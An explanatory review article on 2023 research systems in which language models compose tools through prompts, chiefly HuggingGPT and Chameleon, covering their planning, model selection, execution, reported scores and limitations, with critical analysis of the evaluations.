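# Language models that compose tools through prompts: HuggingGPT, Chameleon and the problem of end-to-end optimisation

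## What are these systems, and why were they built?

HuggingGPT and Chameleon are research systems from 2023 in which a large language model solves a task by calling other programs and combining their results. In *HuggingGPT*, Shen, Song and colleagues (2023) connected ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to models that researchers share on Hugging Face, a public website for machine learning. In *Chameleon*, Lu, Peng and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, a more varied set of tools (an image captioner, a web search engine, Python programs and some hand-written rules) and tested it on school science questions and maths problems about tables. Neither group trained a model for this. The language model reads text about the available tools and writes down which to call, and ordinary software then runs them.

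### The basic terms

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Given "The capital of France is", it continues with "Paris". What it learns is stored in its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion weights. A prompt is the text the model receives before it starts to write, such as the instruction "answer in one sentence" followed by a user's question.

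A prompt can hold examples as well as instructions. In an example from *Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022), GPT-3 receives the lines "good morning -> bonjour" and "good day -> bonne journée", then the unfinished line "good evening ->", and it writes "bonsoir" without any change to its weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, called this in-context learning and typically fitted between 10 and 100 examples into one prompt. They left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or only recognises one from its training. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) leans towards the second reading, treating in-context learning as a way to activate knowledge that the model already has.

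Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on chosen examples, say ten thousand English sentences with their French translations, until it can translate without any examples in the prompt. In 2020 this mostly gave better results than prompting, but Brown and colleagues noted that every new task needed its own dataset, usually of thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. A model is called frozen if its weights are left unchanged, and anything it does differently from one task to the next has to come from the prompt.

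*What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a tool as an interface to a program that runs outside the language model, where the model writes both the call and its inputs. In the paper's example, a user asks about today's weather. The model begins its reply with "It is" and then writes `check_weather()` where the answer should go. Software outside the model sends the call to a weather server, gets back "sunny" and puts that word in place of the call. The model then finishes the sentence. The model itself only produces text, some of which is an instruction that another program can carry out. Under this definition, a calculator, a program that posts a message on a website and another neural network are all tools, as long as software can call them by name and hand them inputs.

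Current models still use this mechanism. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) describes them in nearly the same terms. The model receives the user's query and the tool descriptions, writes a call with a tool's name and arguments, and continues with the result added to its context.

### What chat models lacked in early 2023

In early 2023, ChatGPT could only take in and produce text, so it could not interpret a photograph. It also had no current information. Engadget's *ChatGPT's new plugins will deliver real-time stats*, a news story from March of that year, gave the example of a sports chatbot that could discuss games up to 2021, when OpenAI had assembled the training data, but had no information about 2022.

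Exact arithmetic was another weak spot. Karpas, Abend and colleagues (2022), in *MRKL Systems*, reprinted GPT-3's scores at addition: 100% right with two-digit numbers, 80.4% with three digits, 25.5% with four and 9.3% with five. They expected larger models to improve, but never to match the reliability of a pocket calculator from the 1970s. (GPT-3 was almost three years old by early 2023 and its successors could add better. Still, Lu and colleagues listed precise mathematical reasoning among the things language models could not do.)

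Other models did well at many of the jobs that language models couldn't do. Some drew pictures from sentences, described pictures, or estimated how far away each part of a scene was. Others turned text into speech or looked up answers in tables. In *Language Models and Friends*, Wolfe calls them "narrow experts", meaning that each is accurate at the one task it learned, has a fixed format for input and output, and is useless for anything else. Hugging Face hosted thousands of them, free to download. Shen and colleagues noted that these models still beat the big general models on some hard tasks.

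One alternative to these systems was to train a single model to do everything. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Visual ChatGPT*, decided against this because of the data and computing power it would take, and because adding video or voice would mean doing it again. Karpas and colleagues, at AI21 Labs, made a related argument about fine-tuning. A large model tuned for one task loses its versatility. If it is tuned on a hundred tasks at once, adding another means retraining on the whole set, because a network that trains only on the new task tends to lose the old ones. Both arguments concern the resources that training requires, and neither rules out that a single model might do the job better.

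### Choosing tools by reading

These systems share the idea, stated by Shen and colleagues, that "each AI model can be described in the form of language". If so, a language model can choose among tools as it does everything else, by reading a prompt and predicting suitable text. The tool description is the text that specifies what a tool does, what it takes in and what it returns. In Visual ChatGPT, each description consists of a name, a note on when to use the tool (for instance, to change the style of a picture), the input and output formats, and sometimes an example. HuggingGPT got its descriptions with little extra work, since models on Hugging Face usually come with a written summary, the "model card".

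*ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) gave its language model the name, inputs and outputs of each function, with a comment on its purpose and some examples of use, but none of the code behind it. This saved room in the prompt and let the researchers replace the code later without changing the prompt.

Tools also return their results as text or as filenames. Because of this text interface, ChatGPT never receives the user's picture in Wu and colleagues' system. The software saves the picture under a unique filename and adds a made-up exchange to the conversation history, in which the user gives the filename and ChatGPT confirms that the image has arrived. ChatGPT then uses the filename to refer to the picture. When a tool turns the picture into an outline drawing, for example, the new filename includes both the operation and the name of the source file, so ChatGPT has some information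 about what the new file contains.

### Planning first, or one call at a time

A plan-first system writes out every call before any tool runs. One example in HuggingGPT's planning prompt uses two entries to produce a new picture of "a girl reading a book" from an existing image. Entry 0 detects the pose in the existing image. Entry 1 generates an image from a pose and a line of text, with a placeholder for entry 0's output as its input image. Software then runs the entries in order and replaces the placeholder with that output. Entries that do not depend on each other can run at the same time. Chameleon also plans first, but its plan is just a list of tool names.

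The other way is to make one call, look at the result, and only then choose the next. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known form of this method. It uses a frozen language model, Google's PaLM with 540 billion weights, with a few worked examples in the prompt. One example asks for the elevation range of the area into which the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny (an episode of mountain building) extends. The first call searches Wikipedia for "Colorado orogeny". The second looks for "eastern sector" on that page and finds that it extends into the High Plains. The third searches for "High Plains" but returns only a notice that the name covers two distinct regions. The fourth searches for the High Plains in the United States and finds the range, about 1,800 to 7,000 feet. Between calls the model writes a "thought", a sentence or two on what it has found and what it still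 needs. A plan written in advance could not have named the High Plains or allowed for the extra search.

How much this helps depends on the task. Yao and colleagues compared ReAct with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in writing but calls no tools. ReAct did better at checking factual claims (60.9% against 56.3%) and slightly worse on questions that combine several Wikipedia pages (27.4% against 29.4%). In a sample of ReAct's wrong answers to those questions, they attributed 47% to faulty reasoning, which included getting stuck repeating the same step, and 23% to searches that returned nothing useful. The gain was much larger on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, where ReAct's best prompt succeeded in 71% of games, compared with 45% for the best prompt that used the same examples without the written reasoning.

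The explanation for that last result is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports that ReAct's success in games like ALFWorld comes from the close similarity between the examples in the prompt and the task, rather than from mixing thoughts with actions. Small changes to the examples, such as swapping in synonyms, hurt performance. Yao and colleagues had written separate examples for each of the game's six types of chore. Similarity can't fully explain the result of their comparison, since the prompts without thoughts used the same examples, but the 2024 finding makes it doubtful that the 71% would carry over to chores unlike the ones in the prompt.

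Going step by step has a structural cost as well. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, point out that a single line of calls leaves no room for running independent calls in parallel, and that an early mistake affects everything after it. (A system that plans first has its own version of the second problem, since a bad plan is bad from the start.)

### Other systems of the period

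MRKL, pronounced "miracle", came out in May 2022 and is the oldest of the group. It has a set of "expert" modules, some neural networks and some ordinary programs such as a calculator, and a router that sends each request to the right one. The router is also a neural network, which AI21 Labs trained to extract the right numbers and operation from a sentence. After training on only single-digit sums, it passed additions of up to nine digits to the calculator without an error. Adding a new module requires retraining the router, which Karpas and colleagues considered a light job.

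Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, went further and fine-tuned the language model itself to call tools. They started from GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion weights, and five tools, among them a calculator and a calendar. With a few examples in its prompt, GPT-J inserted possible tool calls into ordinary web text. The researchers ran all the calls and kept only those that made the following words easier to predict. Their test was

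L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

where L⁺ is the model's prediction error on the following words when it has the call and its result, L⁻ is the smaller of its errors with no call at all and with the call but no result, and τ is a threshold. In a sentence about 400 out of 1,400 people passing a test, a calculator call that returns 0.29 helps the model to predict "29%". Schick and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-J on the text with the useful calls left in. On tests of factual recall the resulting model clearly beat GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger. But its skill with those five tools is now in its weights, and a prompt with a new description in it does not extend that training to a sixth.

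Like HuggingGPT and Chameleon, the remaining three systems rely on prompts and frozen models, and all three work with images. Visual ChatGPT (March 2023) has 22 image models and calls them one at a time. When a user asks for a red flower that follows the depth of a yellow flower in a photo, and then for a cartoon version, it calls a depth estimator, an image generator and a style changer, in that order.

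VisProg, the system in Gupta and Kembhavi's paper, and ViperGPT write programs. In VisProg, GPT-3 reads some instructions paired with short hand-written programs, then writes a program for a new instruction without seeing the image. ViperGPT uses Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, to write full Python. Given a photograph and the question of how many muffins each child can fairly have, Codex wrote a function that finds the muffins and the children and divides the first count by the second, in this case 8 by 2. Python does the division, so the arithmetic is exact. The programs can also use Python's loops and conditions. To find a "drink with zero alcohol", one program goes through the drinks in the picture one by one, identifies each with an image model, checks with a language model whether it contains alcohol, and stops at the first that doesn't. Codex wrote that whole program in advance,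 but what the program does depends on what it finds, so the two ways of working are not entirely distinct.

### Freedom to change tools, and what it costs

Systems built on prompts are plug-and-play, meaning that a developer can add or replace a tool without retraining any model. They can also outperform their individual parts. On RefCOCO, a test of finding the object in an image that a phrase describes, ViperGPT scores 72.0%, while the object detector it calls scores 55.0% by itself. A model trained for the task reached 94.0%. That gap is large, though it is not a clean measure of how much training the parts together would help, because ViperGPT, unlike the trained model, had seen no examples of the task.

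In a chain of frozen models, a wrong final answer does not change any of the models. A detector that missed a muffin will miss it again, and the planner (the language model that picks the tools) will go on writing the same sort of plan. With a single neural network, researchers would normally use the error to adjust all the parts at once. This is end-to-end optimisation, and it is hard to do when the parts are separate programs that exchange words and filenames. Researchers tried joint training in the 2010s with "neural module networks", and Surís and colleagues cite the difficulty of that training as a reason for their own design.

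An early hint of what training might add came from Yao and colleagues, who fine-tuned smaller versions of PaLM on 3,000 of ReAct's own runs that had ended in a correct answer. The 62-billion-parameter version then outperformed every prompting method they had tried on the 540-billion-parameter version. But a planner trained on one set of tools may need more training when the tools change, as MRKL's router does. HuggingGPT and Chameleon do without joint training, so their tools can be changed without retraining the planner.

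## How does HuggingGPT turn a request into a chain of models?

HuggingGPT handles a request in four stages. ChatGPT breaks the request into tasks (task planning) and picks a model from Hugging Face for each one (model selection). Ordinary software then runs the models (task execution), and ChatGPT writes an answer from their results (response generation).

Shen and colleagues' main example starts with a photograph of a boy, example.jpg. The user wants a new picture of a girl reading a book in the same pose as the boy, and then a spoken description of the new picture.

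### Task planning

The planning prompt contains the user's request, the earlier conversation, a list of the 24 kinds of task the system supports, and a template for the plan. The template has four slots per task. `task` is the kind of task, such as object detection. `id` is its identifying number. `dep`, short for dependency, holds the numbers of any earlier tasks whose output this one needs, or -1 if it needs none. `args` holds the inputs, which can be text or the location of an image, sound or video file.

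The placeholder for an earlier task's output is a "resource" tag with that task's number. In this format, the plan for the boy's photograph comes to six tasks:

```
[{"task": "pose-detection",     "id": 1, "dep": [-1], "args": {"image": "example.jpg"}},
 {"task": "pose-text-to-image", "id": 2, "dep": [1],  "args": {"text": "a reading girl", "image": "<resource>-1"}},
 {"task": "image-cls",          "id": 3, "dep": [2],  "args": {"image": "<resource>-2"}},
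 {"task": "object-detection",   "id": 4, "dep": [2],  "args": {"image": "<resource>-2"}},
 {"task": "image-to-text",      "id": 5, "dep": [2],  "args": {"image": "<resource>-2"}},
 {"task": "text-to-speech",     "id": 6, "dep": [5],  "args": {"text": "<resource>-5"}}]
```

Task 1 turns the photograph into a drawing of the boy's pose. Task 2 generates the new picture from that drawing and the words "a reading girl". Of the next three tasks, one classifies the new picture, one finds the objects in it and one writes a caption for it. Task 6 reads the caption aloud.

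The user asked for a picture and a spoken description, but two of the six tasks, classification and object detection, contribute to neither. There is also no task that checks whether the girl's pose matches the boy's.

The prompt also contains demonstrations, which are sample requests with the plan that ChatGPT ought to write for each. In one, the user asks how many objects are in a picture, and the plan is a single object detection. In another, the user asks what animal is in a picture and what it is doing, and the plan runs four different models. ChatGPT may have picked up the habit of adding extra tasks from demonstrations like that one. A third is the two-step plan for "a girl reading a book". The paper's main example is therefore an extension of a plan that ChatGPT already had in its prompt, and it tells us little about unfamiliar requests. (The third demonstration also seems to contain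 a mistake. The user asks for a HED image, which is a kind of outline drawing, but the plan detects a pose.)

Shen and colleagues found that when the demonstrations covered ten kinds of task instead of two, GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, named the right task for 52.83% of single-task requests, up from 43.31%. GPT-4 improved much less, from 65.59% to 67.52%. Using more than four demonstrations brought little further improvement.

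The later stages need the plan in exactly this format. Shen and colleagues therefore set the language model's temperature to 0, which makes it always choose the most likely next token, and slightly raised the probability of characters such as curly brackets. ChatGPT can still write output that software cannot parse. The code for the public demo, in a file called *awesome chat*, shows that ChatGPT then replies as an ordinary chatbot, without a plan.

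### Model selection

For each task in the plan, ChatGPT chooses a model from a multiple-choice list. Software first filters the models by task type, so that only object detectors remain for task 4. It then ranks these by their number of downloads on Hugging Face and puts the top K into a prompt, each with its name, description and some metadata. K is a setting, and it has to be small because the descriptions of all the relevant models would not fit into one prompt. ChatGPT returns the name of one model and a reason for the choice.

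In the main example, the candidates for object detection included a small general detector, a larger one called detr-resnet-101, and a model for finding tables in documents. ChatGPT chose detr-resnet-101. Descriptions are useful here because a ranking by downloads alone would not rule out the table finder.

The demo gives ChatGPT less to choose from. Its code checks which of the first 20 models listed for a task are online, and stops when it has found five. ChatGPT then receives each candidate's likes, language and tags, but only the first 100 characters of its description. For pictures that follow a pose or an outline, the code always uses ControlNet, a family of image generators that work from a guide picture, and gives the preset reason "ControlNet is the best model for this task." It sends translation, summarising and most other writing tasks to ChatGPT itself. The list of models is a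 file that Shen and colleagues uploaded in 2023. It had not changed three years later, so it leaves out models shared on Hugging Face in the meantime.

### What download counts measure

Ranking by downloads makes sense if popular models tend to be good, but the download count is a fairly crude measure. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site's servers count requests for certain files belonging to a model. The figures don't separate one user from another, according to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*, so a program that fetches the same model every night can raise the count each time. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) gives this as a reason not to treat downloads as a measure of quality.

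Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) ran the best direct test of whether a model's downloads predict its performance, in *Model Hubs and Beyond*. They ran the 500 most-downloaded models for sentiment analysis (deciding whether a text is positive, negative or neutral) on the same data. The correlation between download rank and performance was 0.27 on tweets that were easy to classify and 0.24 on ambiguous ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. On hard tweets there was no significant relation. After they fine-tuned all the models on the same tweets, the correlation for easy and ambiguous tweets became slightly negative.

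One model, german-sentiment-bert, ranked 12th by downloads and 266th by performance on the easy tweets. Its name suggests it is meant for German, so a test in English is a poor measure of its quality, and people who work with German texts may have good reasons to download it. But their downloads don't show that the model suits somebody else's task, which is a problem when downloads are used to choose one.

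This study can't settle whether HuggingGPT's ranking was a bad idea. It covers one kind of task, and the top 100 models had over 99.99% of the downloads, so most of the 500 had hardly any. HuggingGPT chooses among a handful at the very top, and a weak correlation across 500 models is poor evidence about those few. Kadasi and colleagues' findings about model cards are more worrying for HuggingGPT, because ChatGPT uses those cards to choose models. About 80% of the cards lacked detailed information on the model and its training, and about 88% of authors overstated their model's performance.

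Popularity is also linked to presentation. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell the most-downloaded tenth of 66,909 models from the bottom 80%. The classifier used 31 features, such as the length of the model card, the number of code examples and the number of files, but no measured accuracy. Given one popular and one unpopular model, it would rank the pair correctly about 86% of the time. Better models may also have longer cards, and the study can't separate the effect of presentation from that of quality. Wu, Yang and colleagues also note that users can sort Hugging Face by downloads, which makes popular models easier to find and so more likely to gain further downloads.

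Willison (2023), in *All models on Hugging Face, sorted by downloads*, called the download ranking a reasonably good proxy for which models are easiest to run on one's own computer. That may be useful to a system that has to run whatever it picks, but it doesn't help when the request needs a specialist model. Ma, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HuggingR4*, give the example of finding all buildings and vehicles in an aerial picture. With 30 model descriptions in its prompt, a language model picked detr-resnet-50, a general detector that is also among HuggingGPT's candidates. The right choice was WALDO-30, which specialises in aerial pictures.

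### Task execution

Each model runs either on the user's machine or on Hugging Face's servers. Local models are faster but fewer, and HuggingGPT uses a local copy whenever it has one. The project's GitHub page, *JARVIS* (2023), recommends 284 gigabytes of disk space, including 126 for ControlNet, and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. A light version needs no downloads but can use only the models that run reliably on Hugging Face's servers.

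Software starts a task as soon as the tasks it depends on have finished. In the main example, task 2 waits for the pose drawing. Once the new picture exists, tasks 3, 4 and 5 can run at the same time, and task 6 starts when the caption is ready.

A task can also depend on the outputs of two others. In an example on the JARVIS page, a user asks for a new image with the pose from one picture and the content of another. In the plan the system returned, one task extracts the pose from the first picture while another captions the second, and the image generator then uses both outputs.

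The demo's code discards the `dep` lists that ChatGPT wrote and recomputes them from the placeholders, so a plan with wrong dependencies still runs in the right order if its placeholders are right.

HuggingGPT deals less well with models that fail. The code records a failed task as finished, with an error message as its result, and still starts the tasks that were waiting for it. If the missing output was an image, those tasks get the failed task's input image instead. If the pose detector crashes in the main example, ControlNet receives the original photograph of the boy instead of a drawing of his pose, and will probably still produce some sort of picture. If the captioner crashes, the speech model gets the unfilled placeholder as its text. The code never prompts ChatGPT to write a new plan. The last prompt includes the error message, so the final answer may mention it, but by then the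 dependent tasks have already run on the wrong inputs.

### Response generation

The last prompt contains the user's request, the plan, the chosen models and all their results. Shen and colleagues instruct ChatGPT to answer the request directly, then describe the process in the first person and give the full path of any file. If there are no results, ChatGPT should say that it couldn't do the task.

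In the main example, ChatGPT begins by telling the user that the original image is of a "boy". It must have taken this from the request, because no model had examined the photograph for anything except a pose. It then goes through the models one by one and reports the caption, "a girl sitting on a bed reading a book", and the location of the sound file.

When two models disagree about a picture, ChatGPT can use only their outputs to decide on an answer. In another of the paper's examples, the user asked what animal was in a picture and what it was doing. A classifier returned "tiger" with a score of 0.886, while the captioner described a striped zebra lying on a rock. ChatGPT answered that it was a tiger lying down, which seems a sensible way to combine the two. But it also said it was 77.8% confident that the animal was lying down, a number that appears nowhere in the results. The model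 that answers questions about pictures had scored "laying down" at 0.739 and "sitting" higher, at 0.829.

The sample conversations on the JARVIS page contain similar errors. When asked for the names in a sentence about Iron Man, ChatGPT listed five that one model had found, but then reported that a second model had failed for lack of input and concluded that it couldn't do the task. In another conversation, it was asked to count the zebras in three pictures. It gave a total of four and added that it had made an outline drawing of a picture the user had never mentioned.

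### How well it worked in 2023

Shen and colleagues tested the planning stage alone with automatic evaluation and the whole system with human evaluation. All the scores are from 2023 and apply to models of that time.

For the planning test, annotators submitted 3,497 requests, and GPT-4 wrote the plan counted as correct for each. A single task was enough for 1,450 requests, while 1,917 needed a sequence of tasks. The other 130 needed a graph, which is a plan that can branch and join, like the one for the boy's photograph. GPT-3.5 got 52.62% of the single-task requests right. Because a graph request can have several good plans, GPT-4 also judged GPT-3.5's plans for those requests and accepted 50.48% of them.

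Experts wrote the plans for a further 46 complex requests, 24 of them sequences and 22 graphs. On these, the language models got the following percentages right. (Alpaca and Vicuna are small models with open weights.)

| Planner | Sequential plans | Graph plans |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7b | 0 | 4.17 |
| Vicuna-7b | 7.45 | 10.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 18.18 | 20.83 |
| GPT-4 | 41.36 | 58.33 |

GPT-3.5's scores amount to four or five correct plans in each column. With so few requests, chance could easily explain why GPT-4 did better on graphs than on sequences, but its lead over GPT-3.5 is large on both. The "complex" requests needed only two tasks on average.

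In the human evaluation, three experts judged how HuggingGPT handled 130 requests. With GPT-3.5 as the language model, 91.22% of the plans and 93.89% of the chosen models could run, but the system resolved only 63.08% of the requests. With Vicuna-13b, it resolved 15.64%.

The two figures above 90% only measure whether a plan or model can run, not whether it does what the user asked, which helps explain why only 63% of requests succeeded. The experts also judged whether each choice was reasonable given the request, and there GPT-3.5 scored 78.47% for plans and 84.29% for models. If the two kinds of error were independent, and either was enough to spoil the answer, about 66% of requests would avoid both, which is close to the actual 63%. This rough calculation suggests that most failures came from choosing the wrong tasks or models, and fewer came from models that did badly at the right task.

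### What the tests leave out

The automatic test checked only the kinds of task in a plan and ignored the arguments. A plan that names the right tasks and gives them the wrong files counts as correct. One of the paper's own examples shows why this matters. A user has HuggingGPT make an outline drawing of example.jpg, then asks for a new image based on that drawing and the words "a photo of a zoo". The plan, as printed, calls the right kind of image generator but hands it example.jpg, the original photograph. Shen and colleagues present this conversation as evidence that the system keeps track of earlier results. (TaskBench, a later benchmark, does score arguments.)

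The labels are another weakness, because GPT-4 wrote all of them except the 46 expert plans. Single-task requests occur only in the GPT-4-labelled set, and when GPT-4 planned these requests with the most varied demonstrations, it matched its own labels only 67.52% of the time. Different prompts may explain part of the disagreement, but a score of 52.62% against such labels is hard to interpret.

The human test has its own bias. For each request, the experimenters picked three to five tasks from a list on Hugging Face and made up a request to fit them, whereas real users don't start from a list of what the software can do.

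Shen and colleagues compared only different language models within the same untrained system. They did not compare HuggingGPT with a planner trained for this job, or with a single model trained on the same kinds of request. They also did not test ranking models by downloads against any other way of choosing them. The results show that a better language model makes a better planner, but not how much training would have added.

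### The four limitations that the paper names

Shen and colleagues list planning as the first limitation. HuggingGPT relies on the language model's ability to plan, so they cannot guarantee that a plan will be feasible or optimal. They don't see step-by-step planning as an obvious solution, because it needs many more calls to the language model and one wrong step can send the system into an endless loop.

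HuggingGPT also causes delay, because it has to wait for ChatGPT as well as for the models it runs. The plan for the boy's photograph can take eight calls to ChatGPT (one to plan, up to six to choose models and one to write the answer).

The third limitation is prompt length. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each model can take in only a limited number. Shen and colleagues considered even 32,000 tokens too few for connecting large numbers of models. In Ma and colleagues' aerial example, the prompt with 30 descriptions came to 61,512 tokens. Their method, which searches the descriptions in several rounds before reading any in full, needed 8,934.

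The last limitation is instability. A language model sometimes fails to follow its instructions or gives a wrong answer, and either can stop the program. When ChatGPT's choice of model is not in a valid format, the demo's code searches the reply for anything that looks like a model's name. Outside services can also cause trouble, since many of the models run on computers that HuggingGPT's users don't control. By May 2026 the demo's page on Hugging Face showed a runtime error.

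## How does Chameleon combine tools to answer reasoning questions?

Chameleon's plans are simpler than HuggingGPT's, and its tests are easier to interpret. Lu and colleagues ran it on two sets of school questions with known answers, so its scores can be compared with those of the same language model without tools and a small model trained on the same questions.

One set is ScienceQA. Pan Lu led the work on this dataset before leading the work on Chameleon. Lu, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Learn to Explain*, collected 21,208 multiple-choice questions from elementary and high school science lessons, 48.7% of them with a picture. The other set is TabMWP (Tabular Math Word Problems), whose tables include price lists, tax forms and bus timetables.

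### The plan and the cache

The planner reads a question and writes down the names of tools, which Lu and colleagues call modules, in the order they should run:

p ← P(x₀; I, M, G, D)

Here p is the plan, P is the planner (ChatGPT or GPT-4) and x₀ is the question with its table or picture. The other four symbols are parts of the prompt, where I is the instruction, M is the list of modules with their descriptions, G is the constraints on the order of modules, and D is a few sample questions with their plans.

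A plan for a science question might be `["Text_Detector", "Knowledge_Retrieval", "Solution_Generator", "Answer_Generator"]`. Unlike a HuggingGPT plan, it has no arguments or placeholders. Software matches each name to a module and runs the modules in order.

The modules share two stores of information. One is the current input, x, which holds the question, the table and the picture. The other is the cache, c, which holds what earlier modules have produced. At step t, module Mₜ reads both and returns an output yₜ, and then software updates both:

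yₜ ← Mₜ(xₜ₋₁; cₜ₋₁)

xₜ ← update_input(xₜ₋₁, yₜ)

cₜ ← update_cache(cₜ₋₁, yₜ)

The output of the last module is the answer. A module that shortens a table changes the input, so later modules receive the short table instead of the original. A module that captions a picture adds its caption to the cache without changing the input.

Lu and colleagues wrote the two update functions for each module by hand. The planner therefore doesn't pass anything to the tools, so it can't give one the wrong file, as ChatGPT did in one of HuggingGPT's examples. But someone has to write these functions for every new tool. The plan is also just a list of names, which can't specify that a tool should run on one picture and not on another, so Chameleon can't make branching plans like HuggingGPT's.

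Each ScienceQA question comes with labels for its school grade, subject, topic and the skill it tests, such as "Identify how particle motion affects temperature and pressure". Chameleon includes these labels in its prompts for planning, background knowledge and the solution. A real user would be unlikely to supply them, so planning is easier than it would be for a question typed into a chat window. The labels probably don't distort the comparison with GPT-4 alone, which uses the same solution prompt.

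If a plan breaks the rules, software replaces it with a default, so Chameleon can still try to answer the question without the plan's extra tools. A ScienceQA plan has to end with the Solution Generator and the Answer Generator. If it doesn't, Chameleon runs only those two modules, which amounts to ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. A TabMWP plan has to include the Answer Generator and generate any program before checking or running it. If it doesn't, Chameleon writes a program, checks it, runs it and extracts the answer.

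### The thirteen modules

| Module | What it does | What it runs on | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Retrieval | Writes background facts for the question | Language model | Both |
| Solution Generator | Reasons step by step to a solution | Language model | Both |
| Answer Generator | Extracts a short final answer | Hand-written rules | Both |
| Query Generator | Writes a search query | Language model | ScienceQA |
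| Bing Search | Returns the top three search results | Web search | ScienceQA |
| Image Captioner | Describes the picture in a short caption | Hugging Face model | ScienceQA |
| Text Detector | Finds words in the picture and their positions | Program from GitHub | ScienceQA |
| Row Lookup | Keeps only the relevant rows of a table | Language model | TabMWP |
| Column Lookup | Keeps only the relevant columns | Language model | TabMWP |
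| Table Verbalizer | Turns a table into sentences | Language model | TabMWP |
| Program Generator | Writes a Python program | Language model | TabMWP |
| Program Verifier | Checks the program for errors | Python | TabMWP |
| Program Executor | Runs the program | Python | TabMWP |

Seven of Chameleon's thirteen tools are prompts to the language model itself. Knowledge Retrieval, for example, prompts GPT-4 to write background on the topic from its own weights, without looking anything up. Chameleon stores the result in the cache and gives it back to GPT-4 when it writes the solution. A good part of a Chameleon chain is therefore one language model working in stages, and some of the gain attributed to tools may come from writing more before answering.

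In the first public version of the code, the Image Captioner and Text Detector did not have to run live because the program read captions and detected text from stored files, according to the code's instructions, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *187-chameleon-plug-and-play-compositional-reasoning-with-large-language-models*. This shouldn't affect the scores, since a stored caption is as good as a fresh one, but anyone who wanted to ask about a new picture had to connect the two models first.

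### An advertisement and a hiking trip

One ScienceQA question shows an advertisement for paper plates and asks whether it appeals mainly to emotion (pathos), character (ethos) or reason (logos). GPT-4's plan used the same four modules as the sample plan above.

The Text Detector found five pieces of text and their positions in the picture. Together they read "Earthzy paper plates now carry the Sierra Club seal of approval". Knowledge Retrieval then added definitions of the three appeals, including ethos, which relies on the speaker's credibility or authority. With all of this in its prompt, the Solution Generator classified the appeal as ethos because the advertisement relies on the authority of the Sierra Club, a respected environmental organisation. The Answer Generator matched ethos to option B, the correct answer.

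This plan is identical to the one in the example that Lu and colleagues print with the planning prompt, for a question about the temperature of two gases. The planner didn't have to compose a new plan, but it had to infer that an advertisement, like a diagram of gas particles, might contain text worth reading.

One TabMWP problem gives a table of the miles that Wanda hiked on each day of a camping trip (10, 9, 10, 5 and 9) and asks for the median. GPT-4 planned a sequence of five modules. Knowledge Retrieval supplied the definition of the median as the middle value once the numbers are in order. The Program Generator wrote a short Python program that sorts the list into 5, 9, 9, 10, 10 and averages the values at the two middle positions, which are the same position when the list has an odd length. The Program Verifier accepted the program, the Program Executor ran it and got 9.0, and the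 Answer Generator returned that number.

A right answer doesn't prove that each tool contributed to it. In another ScienceQA example, the user asks which animal's skin suits it to cold places, a Eurasian lynx or a thorny devil (a desert lizard). The picture shows a polar bear. Chameleon captioned the picture, wrote a search query and searched the web. Lu and colleagues print two results, which describe the coats of polar bears and other snow animals but don't mention a lynx. GPT-4 noted that the polar bear wasn't among the options and picked the lynx because it lives in colder regions than the lizard, which it could have done without a search.

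### How much of the gain came from tools

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on each test. "Step by step" is chain-of-thought prompting, and "writing programs" means the language model writes Python code and software runs it.

| System | ScienceQA | TabMWP |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, step by step | 78.31 | 82.03 |
| ChatGPT, writing programs | – | 89.49 |
| Chameleon with ChatGPT | 79.93 | 93.28 |
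| GPT-4, step by step | 83.99 | 90.81 |
| GPT-4, writing programs | – | 96.93 |
| Chameleon with GPT-4 | 86.54 | 98.78 |
| People | 88.40 | 90.22 |

(For ScienceQA, the people were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, who had at least a high school degree and had passed some qualifying questions.)

Lu and colleagues report that Chameleon improved on the best published ScienceQA result for a prompted model by 11.37 points. That earlier result was 75.17%, from GPT-3 reasoning step by step. GPT-4 without any tools had already gained 8.82 of those points, and the tools added the other 2.55. On TabMWP, they report a 17-point improvement over Codex, which wrote several programs per problem and took a vote on the answer. GPT-4 writing a single program had already gained about 15 of those points.

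That way of counting slightly understates what tools contribute on TabMWP, because running a program is itself tool use. Compared with GPT-4 reasoning in words, tools add 8 points, about 6 from running programs and 2 from Chameleon's other modules. The 2-point gain is small, but it reduces the share of wrong answers by 60%, from 3.07% to 1.22%. On ScienceQA, the share of wrong answers fell by only 16%, from 16.01% to 13.46%.

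How much tools help also depends on the language model. On TabMWP, tools raised ChatGPT's score more than GPT-4's (11 points against 8), perhaps only because ChatGPT had more room to improve. On ScienceQA, GPT-4 gained more (2.55 points against 1.62).

The tools helped on questions with pictures, which GPT-4 couldn't read. On these questions in ScienceQA, Chameleon scored 77.64%, compared with 71.49% for GPT-4 alone. On questions with neither a picture nor an accompanying text, Chameleon did slightly worse than GPT-4 alone (92.13% against 92.89%).

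GPT-4 alone got 71.49% of the picture questions right, while random guessing would score about 40%. Its plan had only the Solution Generator and the Answer Generator, so it had no caption or detected text. It could still do well because many of the questions can be answered without the picture. *MMICL* (2023) reports a check of 2,017 test questions with pictures, which found that 1,005 did not need them. One is which of two frogs, both named in the question, blends in among dead leaves. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) describes the same problem in several popular picture benchmarks, including ScienceQA.

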